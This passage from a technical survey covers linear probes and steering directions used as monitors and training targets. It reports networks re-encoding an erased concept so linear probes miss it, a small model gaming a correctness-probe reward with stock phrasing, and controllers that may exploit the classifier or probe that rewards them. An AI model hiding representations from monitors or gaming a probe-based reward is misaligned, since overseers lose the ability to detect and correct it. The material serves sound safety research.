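When refits were infrequent, the network had time to rebuild a linear copy of the unwanted feature. The copy shared its direction with core features, so erasing it also destroyed them, and the network then performed no better than guessing. When refits were frequent, the linear probe detected almost none of the unwanted feature, but the network still used it and was nearly as accurate as it could be. A nonlinear probe could predict the feature with an R² of 0.99.

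The difference comes from how fast the two encodings grow. A linear copy grows quickly, but each refit of the linear erasure removes it. The erasure doesn't remove a nonlinear code, which grows slowly at first because the block above has to learn to decode it. Frequent refits therefore give the nonlinear code time to overtake the linear copy.

Fel and colleagues found that the code was roughly the product of the unwanted feature, x, and a core feature, c. Suppose x and c are each either 1 or −1, and the activation contains c and x·c.

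| x | c | Activation (c, x·c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

The two points with x = 1 average to (0, 0), and so do the two with x = −1, so there is no difference of means to erase. A linear probe with weights a and b gives scores of a + b and −(a + b) when x = 1, and a − b and −(a − b) when x = −1. Both pairs are symmetric around zero, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Multiplying the two coordinates, c and x·c, recovers x because c² = 1.

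A later layer can recover x without multiplying anything. For an activation (h₁, h₂) from the table,

|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂| = 2x

and a layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can compute absolute values. Something similar may have happened above layer 9 in the Waterbirds model, although that experiment only showed that the information was in the spread of the activations, not that it had this exact form.

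Information that survives at one layer restores the unwanted behaviour only if later layers can decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed the block above the projection, a nonlinear probe still had an R² of 0.93, but accuracy fell to 0.50.

These results come from one random seed and a very small network. Frequent refitting also doesn't always seem to hide concepts from linear probes, since Libon and colleagues refitted their harmfulness probes after every update and new linear probes still worked. No task reward in those runs depended on harmful content, so training may have put little pressure on the models to encode harmfulness in a way linear probes couldn't detect. How many steps a concept takes to return depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would help with the task, so the boundary between 10 and 20 steps applies only to this network.

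Fel and colleagues do not claim to have found every possible encoding. A nonlinear probe at one layer and token could miss a concept if the model combined it with several core features at once or distributed it across layers or tokens.

### Does the direction mean the same on new examples?

Most of these tests measure AUROC, which checks only the weaker requirement for keeping a meaning, that the ranking survives. Tsatsos gives an example in which the stronger requirement failed because a score above zero no longer meant the same thing. At the same threshold, the harmfulness probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's alarming but benign requests on the reasoning models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models, even though AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. A developer who checked only AUROC would not notice this until users complained about blocked requests.

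A direction's meaning can also change at some tokens and not at others. Laubrock applied probes from base models to versions that developers had trained further. The probes still worked at the tokens of the text being examined. Many already had the maximum measurable accuracy there, which made losses hard to detect, but losses were small even where they could be detected. The probes transferred less well to the last token, where the model forms its answer, and for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper passages they hardly transferred at all. A direction validated on the tokens of a request may therefore be unreliable where the model decides how to respond.

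Text unlike anything in the test set is a harder problem. Suppose every harmful answer in the old examples contains explicit instructions and no harmless answer does. After training, a direction that tracks harm and one that tracks explicit instructions would classify those examples equally well. If the model has learned to give harmful advice through hints, only the direction that tracks harm would detect it. Refitting the probe on the old examples cannot help, because they contain nothing that distinguishes the two directions.

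*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that addresses part of this problem. Its artificial data follow known rules, some of which the researchers delete. They fit a linear probe for a hidden symbol using only examples that follow the remaining rules, then test it on examples that follow the deleted ones. High accuracy requires that the model still represents the deleted cases and encodes the symbol the same way in both sets of examples. Someone monitoring harmfulness could fit a probe on some kinds of harmful answer and test it on others, before and after training. To find out whether the direction still works on the trained model's own answers, they would also need to collect those answers and have someone label them without seeing the probe's scores.

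## Directions that predict a behaviour and directions that cause it

Even a direction that keeps its meaning may have no influence on what the model says. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a jacket is waterproof. It isn't, but the chatbot says yes. One direction in the chatbot's activations might represent that the answer contradicts the product description. Another might represent the customer's hope for a yes and make that answer more likely. A probe could detect the lie from either direction. But changing the activations along the first direction might not change the answer, while changing them along the second might make the chatbot say that the jacket isn't waterproof.

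Optimizing only directions that cause the behaviour therefore seems sensible. But an accurate probe is not enough to find them, and even a direction proven to cause the behaviour can be a poor target.

### Why the best detector can point the wrong way

Neuroscientists meet this problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that a large weight on a sensor does not mean that the sensor picks up the signal of interest. Suppose one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so both sensors get weights of equal size, although the second records none of the signal.

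Another of their examples has numbers, which apply equally well to activations with two coordinates. Let harmful answers average (1.5, 0) and harmless ones (−1.5, 0), and let both groups vary around their averages with the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The difference of means is (3, 0), so only the first coordinate's average changes with harmfulness. The best linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹(3, 0), which are proportional to (1, 2). It weights the second coordinate twice as heavily as the first, even though the second coordinate's average is the same in both groups.

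The second coordinate helps because it tends to be low when chance makes the first high, so adding twice the second cancels much of the noise. The gap between the groups is 3 with either set of weights, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 1.01 to 0.65. The weights that make the classifier more accurate therefore point 63° away from the direction in which harmfulness moves the activations.

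That turn does no harm in a monitor, but it matters when someone uses the direction to change a model. Suppose a later layer computes s = u · h, and a developer wants s not to depend on harmfulness, which requires u · (1, 0) = 0. If the developer instead penalizes dependence on the probe's direction, training could produce u = (2, −1), because (2, −1) · (1, 2) = 0. Moving from the average harmless answer to the average harmful one would then still change s by 6.

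Fel and colleagues found the same problem on Waterbirds, the bird photographs whose backgrounds give away the label. With the image model frozen, penalizing dependence on the difference of means gave about 90% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with about 80% for a fitted probe's direction. They also tried a range of directions, each chosen to maximize

R²(v) · V(v)^γ

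where R² is the squared correlation with the concept and V is the variance of the activations along v. Setting γ to 0 gives the most accurate linear detector, 1 gives the difference of means, and very large values give the direction of greatest variance. Accuracy was only 61% to 63% at γ = 0 and levelled off at its best between 1 and 2. The best detector was the worst direction to penalize.

Even so, a difference of means shows only how activations differ, and later layers may ignore the difference.

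### Testing whether a model uses a direction

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activations and observing the output. Steering adds the direction to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation removes the direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Both tests require a comparison with random directions, since any large change can disrupt a model.

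In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a thorough form of ablation and applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's last layer, then removed the directions it used. They repeated both steps on what was left until no classifier did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how well BERT still predicted words, compared with its original accuracy of 94%.

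| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
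| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but removing the boundary information did not reduce the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers had already used it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much performance fell when the information was removed.

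The result for grammatical relations is much less informative. Removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys most of what the layer contains, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. Word accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the ablation for grammatical relations had also removed other information.

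Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. In the tests above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that a direction with no role in ordinary conversation could still matter when, for example, a user pressures a model to lie.

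### The argument for optimizing causes

The case for causal targets can be put in three steps.

1. Optimizing a proxy fails when the proxy can change without the target property changing.
2. If the proxy causes the property, changing the proxy changes the property.
3. Developers should therefore optimize directions that cause the behaviour they want.

This is a sensible answer to causal Goodhart, in which someone improves a measurement that has no influence on the goal. It would rule out the chatbot's contradiction direction, but both premises leave out important cases.

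The property may have other causes. The chatbot might call the jacket waterproof because the customer hopes for a yes, or because the shop's instructions say to close the sale. Let a and b be the strengths of these two influences. Suppose training favours the reassuring answer, which requires a + b = 1, and also penalizes the influence of the customer's hopes:

(a + b − 1)² + λa²

If the model starts with a = 1 and b = 0, training can bring this loss to zero by moving to a = 0 and b = 1. The penalized cause is then gone, but the model still tells the customer that the jacket is waterproof.

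A direction may also improve a behaviour only within its normal range of values. Suppose raising a direction's value by x changes honesty by x − x²/4. The benefit peaks at x = 2 and falls to zero at x = 4, and at x = 6 honesty is 3 units lower than at the start. A steering test at modest strength would find a real causal effect, but an optimizer that pushed x past 4 would make the model less honest than it was at the start.

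Training can change whether a direction causes a behaviour. A steering test's result applies only to the model's current weights. After further training, later layers may no longer respond to the direction, or the model may encode the concept elsewhere. Using a frozen copy of the model to score the text avoids these changes. But even if the direction controls what the frozen copy writes, the copy's score for text written by another model can still be wrong.

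Finally, a steering test shows only that a direction causes whatever the researchers measure. If a direction made the chatbot begin its answers with "to be completely frank", a grader who judged tone would conclude that the direction causes honesty. Comparing the answers with the product description would show that it only makes the chatbot sound honest.

A steering or ablation test can rule out a direction that has no effect on the behaviour, but a direction that does affect it may still fail as a training target.

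### A near-perfect correctness probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested one probe as a monitor, a steering direction and a reward in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a student project report for a Stanford course. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, where there was no forbidden file to open. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward came from a program that checked each equation.

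After that training, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether its equation would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Steering along the probe's direction produced no comparable gain. At the three strengths tested, accuracy was 7 percentage points lower, 2 points higher and 3 points lower than with steering in a random direction.

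They then replaced the program's verdict with the probe's score and trained for 100 steps from two starting points. The probe stayed fixed, but they updated the copy of the model it read to the latest checkpoint each round, so the reader was not frozen in the sense used here.

| Starting model | Average probe score | Average score from the checking program | Accuracy of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
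| Already trained with the program's reward | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55% → 24% |
| Trained only on example solutions | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29% → 7% |

In the run that began with the better model, the program's score hardly changed for the first 20 steps, so a short trial would have missed the problem. By step 60, the probe score was 0.95 and the program's score was 0.39.

The models had learned to write in the style of correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock wording, such as "step by step" and "therefore". After the weaker starting model was trained on the probe, every one of its answers contained at least three kinds, compared with 15% of answers from the model trained with the program's reward. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the probe-trained model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

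These results fit the argument for causal targets, since the direction failed the steering test and then failed as a reward. They don't show that a causal direction would have done better, because the project never used one as a reward. The stock phrases suggest a simpler explanation, that the probe learned to detect a style of writing instead of correctness. Correct solutions in its training data tended to use this style, and it had no set of wrong answers in the same style for contrast.

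Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that training turned the direction into a partial cause of correct answers. When they repeated the steering test on one of the collapsed models, the probe's direction beat a random one by 8 points at one strength but did 5 points worse at double that strength. The original test used only 97 partly written answers, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

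Two milder uses of the probe avoided the collapse. In the first, the reward was the probe score multiplied by the program's score, which is at most 0.1 for a wrong answer. In the second, the program supplied the reward, and the probe was used to select four of every eight answers for the model to learn from. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher with the first method and 1.5 points higher with the second than with the program's reward alone, but neither gain was statistically significant when the analysis used one answer per problem. Both methods need a program that can check whether an answer is correct, and developers have no such program for honesty or harmlessness.

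### Features that rose without helping a robot

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, describes a similar failure in Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model and tested it in simulation. Some features tracked the task and its current phase, and in a small pilot some were associated with success. The researchers then had the model propose several short sequences of actions and carried out the one with the highest feature-based reward, without training the model.

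This selection raised the reward far above that of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot succeeded in only one of four test episodes. Octo-Base on its own succeeded in all four, and the researchers' manual sampling procedure succeeded in three. Choosing sequences at random also gave one success, as did choosing them by random features.

Four episodes are too few to measure how much harm the selection did. If two methods were equally good, one would beat the other by at least three successes to one about a quarter of the time. Random features did equally poorly, which suggests that the reranking procedure may have caused some of the harm, whatever reward it used. Still, a much higher reward brought no visible benefit. A feature that is active when the gripper is well placed, for instance, could predict success without indicating which movement to make next.

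### Penalizing what a model relies on

The argument for causal targets is more convincing when the requirement is about causes. A program that screens job applicants may represent an applicant's gender, but its rating should not depend on gender. Fel and colleagues call this requirement a specification of reliance. They can enforce it by adding the Gradient × Input penalty from the Waterbirds experiment to the ordinary training loss. Here the penalty multiplies the slope of the rating s along the gender direction v by the activation's value along v, then squares the product. If s is linear, the product before squaring is the part of the rating that comes from gender. With a slope of 0.5 and an activation of 2 along v, gender contributes 1 point.

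Other versions measure reliance by changing the activation, for example by adding noise along v or replacing its component along v with another applicant's, and recording how much the rating moves. Fel and colleagues prove that, for a linear rating, all these measures are zero exactly when u · v = 0.

The slope and the effect of replacing a value can disagree when the rating is not linear. Suppose the rating is s = max(0, v · h − 3). For an applicant with v · h = 2, the slope is zero, and so is the Gradient × Input penalty. Yet replacing that 2 with another applicant's 5 would raise the rating from 0 to 2. A penalty based on slopes can therefore miss reliance that appears only after a larger change.

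Fel and colleagues checked some of their results by altering the input. They trained one classifier of chainsaw photographs to rely on the saw and another to rely on the surrounding wood. Hiding the wood lowered the second classifier's score by about 75%, while hiding the saw barely affected it. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the classifier relied on, because the test did not depend on the direction v.

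They also applied reliance penalties to chest X-rays. In their 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, and no other patient did. An ordinary classifier was right only 33.3% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%. A language model without access to drain labels picked out sparse-autoencoder features that seemed irrelevant to the disease. Penalizing reliance on directions derived from those features matched or beat the classifier trained on balanced data in several cases. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes that combination's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

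Sparse-autoencoder features were useful here, although they had failed as a reward for the robot. One difference is that a reliance penalty stops pushing once reliance reaches zero, whereas the robot always chose actions with higher feature scores.

### Sycophancy that no single example teaches

OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although hardly any of the examples were sycophantic. A language-model judge flagged sycophancy more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. To measure sycophancy, Fel and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions, told it that its answer was wrong and counted how often it changed its answer.

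A likely explanation is that the model learned from the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. Most preferred answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters, and most rejected ones came from a version with 0.6 billion. Earlier work found the larger model more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Even if no answer in the data flatters anyone, training a model to resemble the larger one and differ from the smaller one may pass on the larger model's tendencies.

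This would explain why filtering the data and adjusting the reward had failed. Even removing 30,000 pairs with the highest probe scores reduced sycophancy only slightly.

The reliance penalty acts on the computation that DPO trains. DPO increases a margin m, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the model before DPO. Fel and colleagues therefore trained on

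L = L_DPO + λ E[((∇m · v)(h · v))²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and v is a difference of means for sycophancy, which they computed from the model before DPO and checked by steering. The model may still learn to prefer the better answer, but it pays a cost if the preference depends on v.

With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as it had been before DPO and kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the best values of λ were between 0.1 and 1. The average difference between preferred and rejected answers was almost at right angles to the sycophancy direction, with a cosine below 0.1. That may be why blocking the direction removed so little of what DPO was meant to teach.

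It is less clear that the penalty worked because it targeted a cause. The versions that add noise or swap components also measure how much the margin depends on v, but they failed to control sycophancy. Preventative steering, which adds v to the activations during training and has no reliance penalty, worked moderately well. Fel and colleagues suspect that Gradient × Input and preventative steering succeeded because they strongly change the direction of the training updates, while the other methods need some visible sycophancy in the data.

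As on Waterbirds, the model could also lower this penalty by shrinking its activations along the direction while still using it. Most of the weight changes were in the few layers just before the penalized one, and copying five layers into the ordinary DPO model substantially reduced its sycophancy. This suggests that training changed what reached the penalized layer at least as much as how later layers used it.

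The behavioural test is also narrow. It counts any change of answer after a challenge as a failure, so a model that never backed down would get a perfect score, even when its first answer was wrong. A fuller test would also measure how often the model accepts a correct objection.

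## How much optimization one-shot edits, steering and reinforcement learning apply

A developer who wants a chat model to stop giving harmful answers could subtract a harmfulness direction from its activations, or train the model against a harmfulness probe for hundreds of updates. Both methods may use the same direction, but training puts far more pressure on it. Four questions help to compare such procedures:

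- How many times does the procedure consult the score?
- Can the model adapt in reply?
- How far do activations leave their normal range?
- Does the change persist in the weights?

Steering normally ends when someone switches it off, but it can be made permanent without further optimization. Xu, Wu and colleagues point out in *Why Steering Works* (2026) that steering amounts to a change of weights. If a layer computes Wh + b and a developer adds mv to the result, a layer with the constant b + mv would give the same output. Saving that constant makes the steering permanent.

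### Choosing among answers

Selection is the easiest kind of pressure to quantify. Suppose a developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the best score. For any answer, let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower. If no answers tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer, while for the best of n it has the density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence between the two is

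∫ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This gives 0.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for four answers, 2.5 for 32, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, if half of a model's answers are the same top-scoring refusal, choosing the best of 1,000 returns that refusal almost every time, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7.

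When choosing among n answers, the divergence grows so slowly with n that reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion answers. Reinforcement learning can reach 20 nats with far fewer, because each update samples from a model that earlier updates have already changed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two methods by setting n = e^Δ for a divergence limit of Δ. On that scale, a training run that ends 7 nats from its starting model corresponds to choosing among about 1,100 answers.

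The number of scored answers can be a misleading measure of optimization, though. The harmfulness training of Libon and colleagues defeated the fixed probes with only 800 answers, but it used the gradient at every token. That gradient contains a slope for each of several thousand coordinates, whereas a reward supplies one number per answer.

### Choosing among edits

A developer who tries several layers and strengths for steering or a weight edit, and keeps the best, is also applying selection. Suppose the developer tries 30 layers at 10 strengths each and tests all 300 settings on 100 prompts. If every setting really works half the time, each measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 300 settings would appear to work about 64% of the time. This inflation has the same cause as the inflated score of the best answer among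 300, though it would be smaller in practice because neighbouring settings tend to have similar errors.

Testing the best-scoring setting on new prompts removes this inflation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions and reported its score on five others. But the same language model judged both sets, so if it overrates a certain kind of answer, the reported score includes that error.

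The choice of setting can also be fairly arbitrary. In one set of results from *SteeringSafety* (2025), five steering methods on the same small model had best layers ranging from 7 to 15, but their best validation scores ranged only from 0.795 to 0.818. The methods may work best at different layers, but with scores this close, some of the choices could be due to chance.

Developers can limit the search for a steering layer and strength in advance. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a layer just past the middle of every model and tuned the strength once, on one small model. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by how well their activations separate positive and negative examples. In one setting, trying only the top three layers recovered a median of 99% of the improvement from a full sweep.

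Repeated measurement doesn't always select for the concept. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search to find the steering strength that gives a target level of coherence. The search may take about ten measurements, but these are of coherence rather than the trait, so it doesn't favour strengths at which the trait score happens to be too high.

### What happens as the push gets stronger

Once someone has chosen the settings, steering applies a fixed change to the activations and doesn't adjust it based on the results. The weights don't change, so the model cannot learn to encode the concept differently. Steering typically fails through extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy stops tracking its target at extreme values. If activations on ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 2 along a unit vector v, adding 10v shifts every activation by five standard deviations, probably far beyond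 the examples researchers used to estimate v.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports how quickly steering can make a model's text incoherent. The researchers added difference-of-means vectors to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and gave it 313 harmful prompts. They counted an answer as coherent if it scored above 50 out of 100.

| Steering strength | Coherent answers | Mean coherence |
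|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | – |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.3 |

Only one answer was both harmful and coherent at strength 1, and at most four were at strength 5. A low count of coherent harmful answers can therefore mean either that the intervention was too weak to have much effect or that it was strong enough to make the answers incoherent.

Stronger steering may also weaken the concept it targets. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception and imitations of famous people. Trait expression usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero. A few traits, mostly to do with formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering. Bas and Novak also found that the separation between positive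 and negative examples did not predict which behaviours steering could produce (correlation −0.05). This is compatible with *Sweep Less, Steer More*, which used separation to choose between layers for one behaviour.

In AxBench, every increase in steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction, whichever method supplied the direction. The concept score rose and then fell when Wu and colleagues steered earlier layers, but mostly kept rising when they steered later ones. Their overall score combined concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. At the chosen strengths, a simple prompt averaged 0.89, the difference of means 0.24 and a linear probe's direction 0.10. The last two detected concepts equally well, both with an AUROC of 0.94, so detection accuracy again did not predict how well a direction changes behaviour.

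Xu and colleagues measured the trade-off without a judge. They took two prepared answers to each prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes produced similar curves as their strength increased. Preference first rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as strength increased. Storing a change in the weights therefore did not make a strong intervention safer.

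Xu and colleagues suggest that utility falls because activations leave the region that later layers were trained to handle. Their equations fit the curves well, but they assume that such a region exists. Their utility measure also counts only the two prepared answers, so an equally good third answer would count as a loss.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical analysis, predicts that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve that levels off rather than falling. This need not contradict Bas and Novak's results, because a concept's words can stay very likely while the answer turns into repetition that a judge no longer recognizes as the trait.

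*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds that trait expression and coherence both get worse as researchers apply more steering vectors at once.

More optimization can also give a better result. Libon and colleagues compared training with their refitted probe loss to two kinds of steering on Mistral, using the same labelled examples. Training gave a better balance between low harmfulness and preserved ability at every amount of data they tried. Steering applies less pressure to the direction, but it cannot correct the damage it does.

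### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines steering with training. It is for cases where a developer has to fine-tune a model on data that might teach it a bad trait. During training, the developer steers the model towards that trait by adding εv to its activations, then stops when training ends. The vector v is the mean activation on answers that show the trait minus the mean activation on answers that show its opposite.

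A simple calculation shows why adding a bad trait might keep a model from learning it. Suppose the training texts call for an activation of 3 along v, and the model's own activation a starts at 0. If the loss is

(a + ε − 3)² / 2

then training moves a towards 3 − ε. Without the vector, a rises to 3 and the model acquires the trait. With ε = 3, the vector already supplies what the data require, so a stays at 0. With ε = 5, training pushes a down to −2 to compensate.

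This loss rewards the model only for predicting the training text, so it creates no direct pressure to hide the trait from a probe. But the model's weights adapt to the vector during training, and those changes remain after the developer removes the vector.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on answers that recommend cruelty and manipulation. They added the vector at layer 20 and had a language model rate the trained model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

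| Strength ε during training | "Evil" score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

A random vector of the same length as the one used at ε = 2 left 98% of the trait, so the direction mattered. The protection also weakened the learning of a harmless habit. When Grant and colleagues wrote all the training answers in capital letters, an unprotected model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, but a model trained with ε = 2 wrote only 50.8% that way. At strengths of 3 or more, the vector almost completely blocked both the evil trait and the harmless habit.

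One common explanation is that the vector accounts for the trait in the data, leaving the weights less to learn. If so, adding the vector should make the training text easier to predict. It did at low strengths, with the lowest prediction loss at ε = 0.75. But at ε = 2, where the protection was stronger, the loss was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without any vector.

The simple calculation allows for both results. The loss falls until the vector supplies as much of the trait as the data require, then rises if it supplies more. Beyond that point, the gradient pushes the model's own activation away from the trait. Grant and colleagues found that the gradient along the evil direction changed sign close to the lowest loss. Training at ε = 2 lowered the model's activations along that direction by 7.0 units, measured without the vector, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised them by 5.7. So at the more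 protective strengths, preventative steering removes the pressure towards the trait and also pushes the model away from it.

The reversed gradient explains only part of the protection from preventative steering. When Grant and colleagues forced the gradient to point away from the evil trait, without any steering, the evil score after one epoch was 0.5 instead of 90.0. But when they removed the gradient's component along the evil direction during preventative steering, the score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2, so some of the protection remained.

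The method also fails for some traits. On the same Qwen model, ε = 2 lowered hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0, and on a smaller Qwen model even ε = 3 had almost no effect.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found side effects that ordinary checks would miss. They trained three models on data that encourages hallucination and increased the steering strength from 0 to 3. The judged trait stayed at 70% or higher, but the success rate of HarmBench attacks, which try to elicit harmful answers, fell from 61–91% to 4–22%. Apparently, the hallucination data had weakened refusals and the steering vector counteracted much of this.

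With sycophancy data, some side effects moved in the opposite direction. Attack success on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance with unsafe XSTest requests rose from 42% to 59%. Coherence did not fall in any of these experiments, and scores on the MMLU knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points within each series. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be noise.

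Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept during training instead of adding it. At chosen layers, a projection removes the activations' component along v, so later layers receive nothing in that direction. The loss therefore has no gradient along v and does not push v · h up or down. The developer removes the projection after training. The likely weakness is that training rebuilds the concept in other directions, as Fel and colleagues found with a similar projection.

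Grant and colleagues' experiments don't establish how well this would work. Deleting the gradient along the evil direction without steering barely changed the score (89.6 instead of 90.0). But later layers could still use that direction, whereas concept ablation removes it from their input.

### Controllers that choose the steering

Steering results depend heavily on the choice of direction. Sparse-autoencoder features scored poorly on AxBench, averaging 0.17. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that such features come close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels them.

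A program can also learn to make this choice while the model generates text. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small network to pick one of about 16,000 features at each token and add its direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The language model's weights stayed fixed, but the small network learned from rewards through proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method, so this was optimization with feedback. It also had far more options than a sweep, which might compare 300 settings. For a 100-token answer, the network could choose among about 16,000¹⁰⁰ sequences of features.

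For harmful requests, the reward came from a classifier that detects refusals, and the same classifier supplied the test score.

| Feature added at each token | Score on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5% |
| Random | 45.4% |
| The most active one | 48.0% |
| Chosen by the controller | 49.1% |

Most of the gain required no learning, since amplifying the most active feature did nearly as well. The score without steering had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs, which is larger than the gain. A version that steered several layers reached 87%. That score could mean that the model gave far fewer harmful answers, or that the controller had learned to produce wording the classifier mislabels as refusal. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their gain partly reflects optimization against the evaluator and recommend using a separate evaluator.

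The controller raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.1% to 55.4%, but most of the gain came from giving answers in the right format. Restricting the model to the letters A to D brought accuracy within 0.4 points of the controller's. When Cho and colleagues applied the MMLU controller to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 10 points.

A controller rewarded by a probe could fail more directly. If it could add vectors one layer below the probe, it might learn to add the direction that lowers the probe's harmfulness score, regardless of what the model wrote. Freezing the model's weights would not prevent this, because the controller would change the probe's input activations.

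Some methods search without training a controller. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes one that optimizes features in the attention layers while the model generates text. This method leaves the weights unchanged, but it is more like the gradient searches that produced fooling images than like adding a fixed vector.

### The procedures compared

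| Procedure | Use of the score | What adapts | Activations | Saved in the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n answers | Once per answer | Nothing | Normal | No |
| One-shot weight edit | Once per test of each setting | Nothing, unless training continues | Outside the normal range if the edit is too strong | Yes |
| Steering | Once per test of each setting | Nothing | Outside the normal range if the push is too strong | No |
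| Preventative steering | Only to choose the layer and strength | The model | Shifted during training | Yes |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Only to choose directions and layers | The model | One component missing during training | Yes |
| Learned controller | Every training answer | The controller | Shifted at each token | No |
| Reinforcement learning on a probe score | Every training answer | The model | Change along with the weights | Yes |
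| Gradients through a probe | Every token, with a slope for each coordinate | The model | Pushed directly against the probe's weights | Yes |

The next table separates failures that researchers have measured from those that the way a procedure works suggests.

| Procedure | Measured failures | Inferred failures |
|---|---|---|
| Best of n answers | Higher feature scores without more success, in a very small robot test | Rare answers that the probe badly overrates, once n is large |
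| One-shot weight edit | Lower utility as researchers scale up weight changes | Return of the concept if training continues |
| Steering | Incoherent or irrelevant text at high strengths | Inflated results for the best setting in a wide search |
| Preventative steering | Weak protection against some traits, loss of harmless habits, changes in refusal | A trait learned along directions that the vector doesn't cover |
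| Concept ablation fine-tuning | – | Return of the concept in another direction |
| Learned controller | Lower accuracy on a different task | Exploitation of the classifier or probe that supplies the reward |
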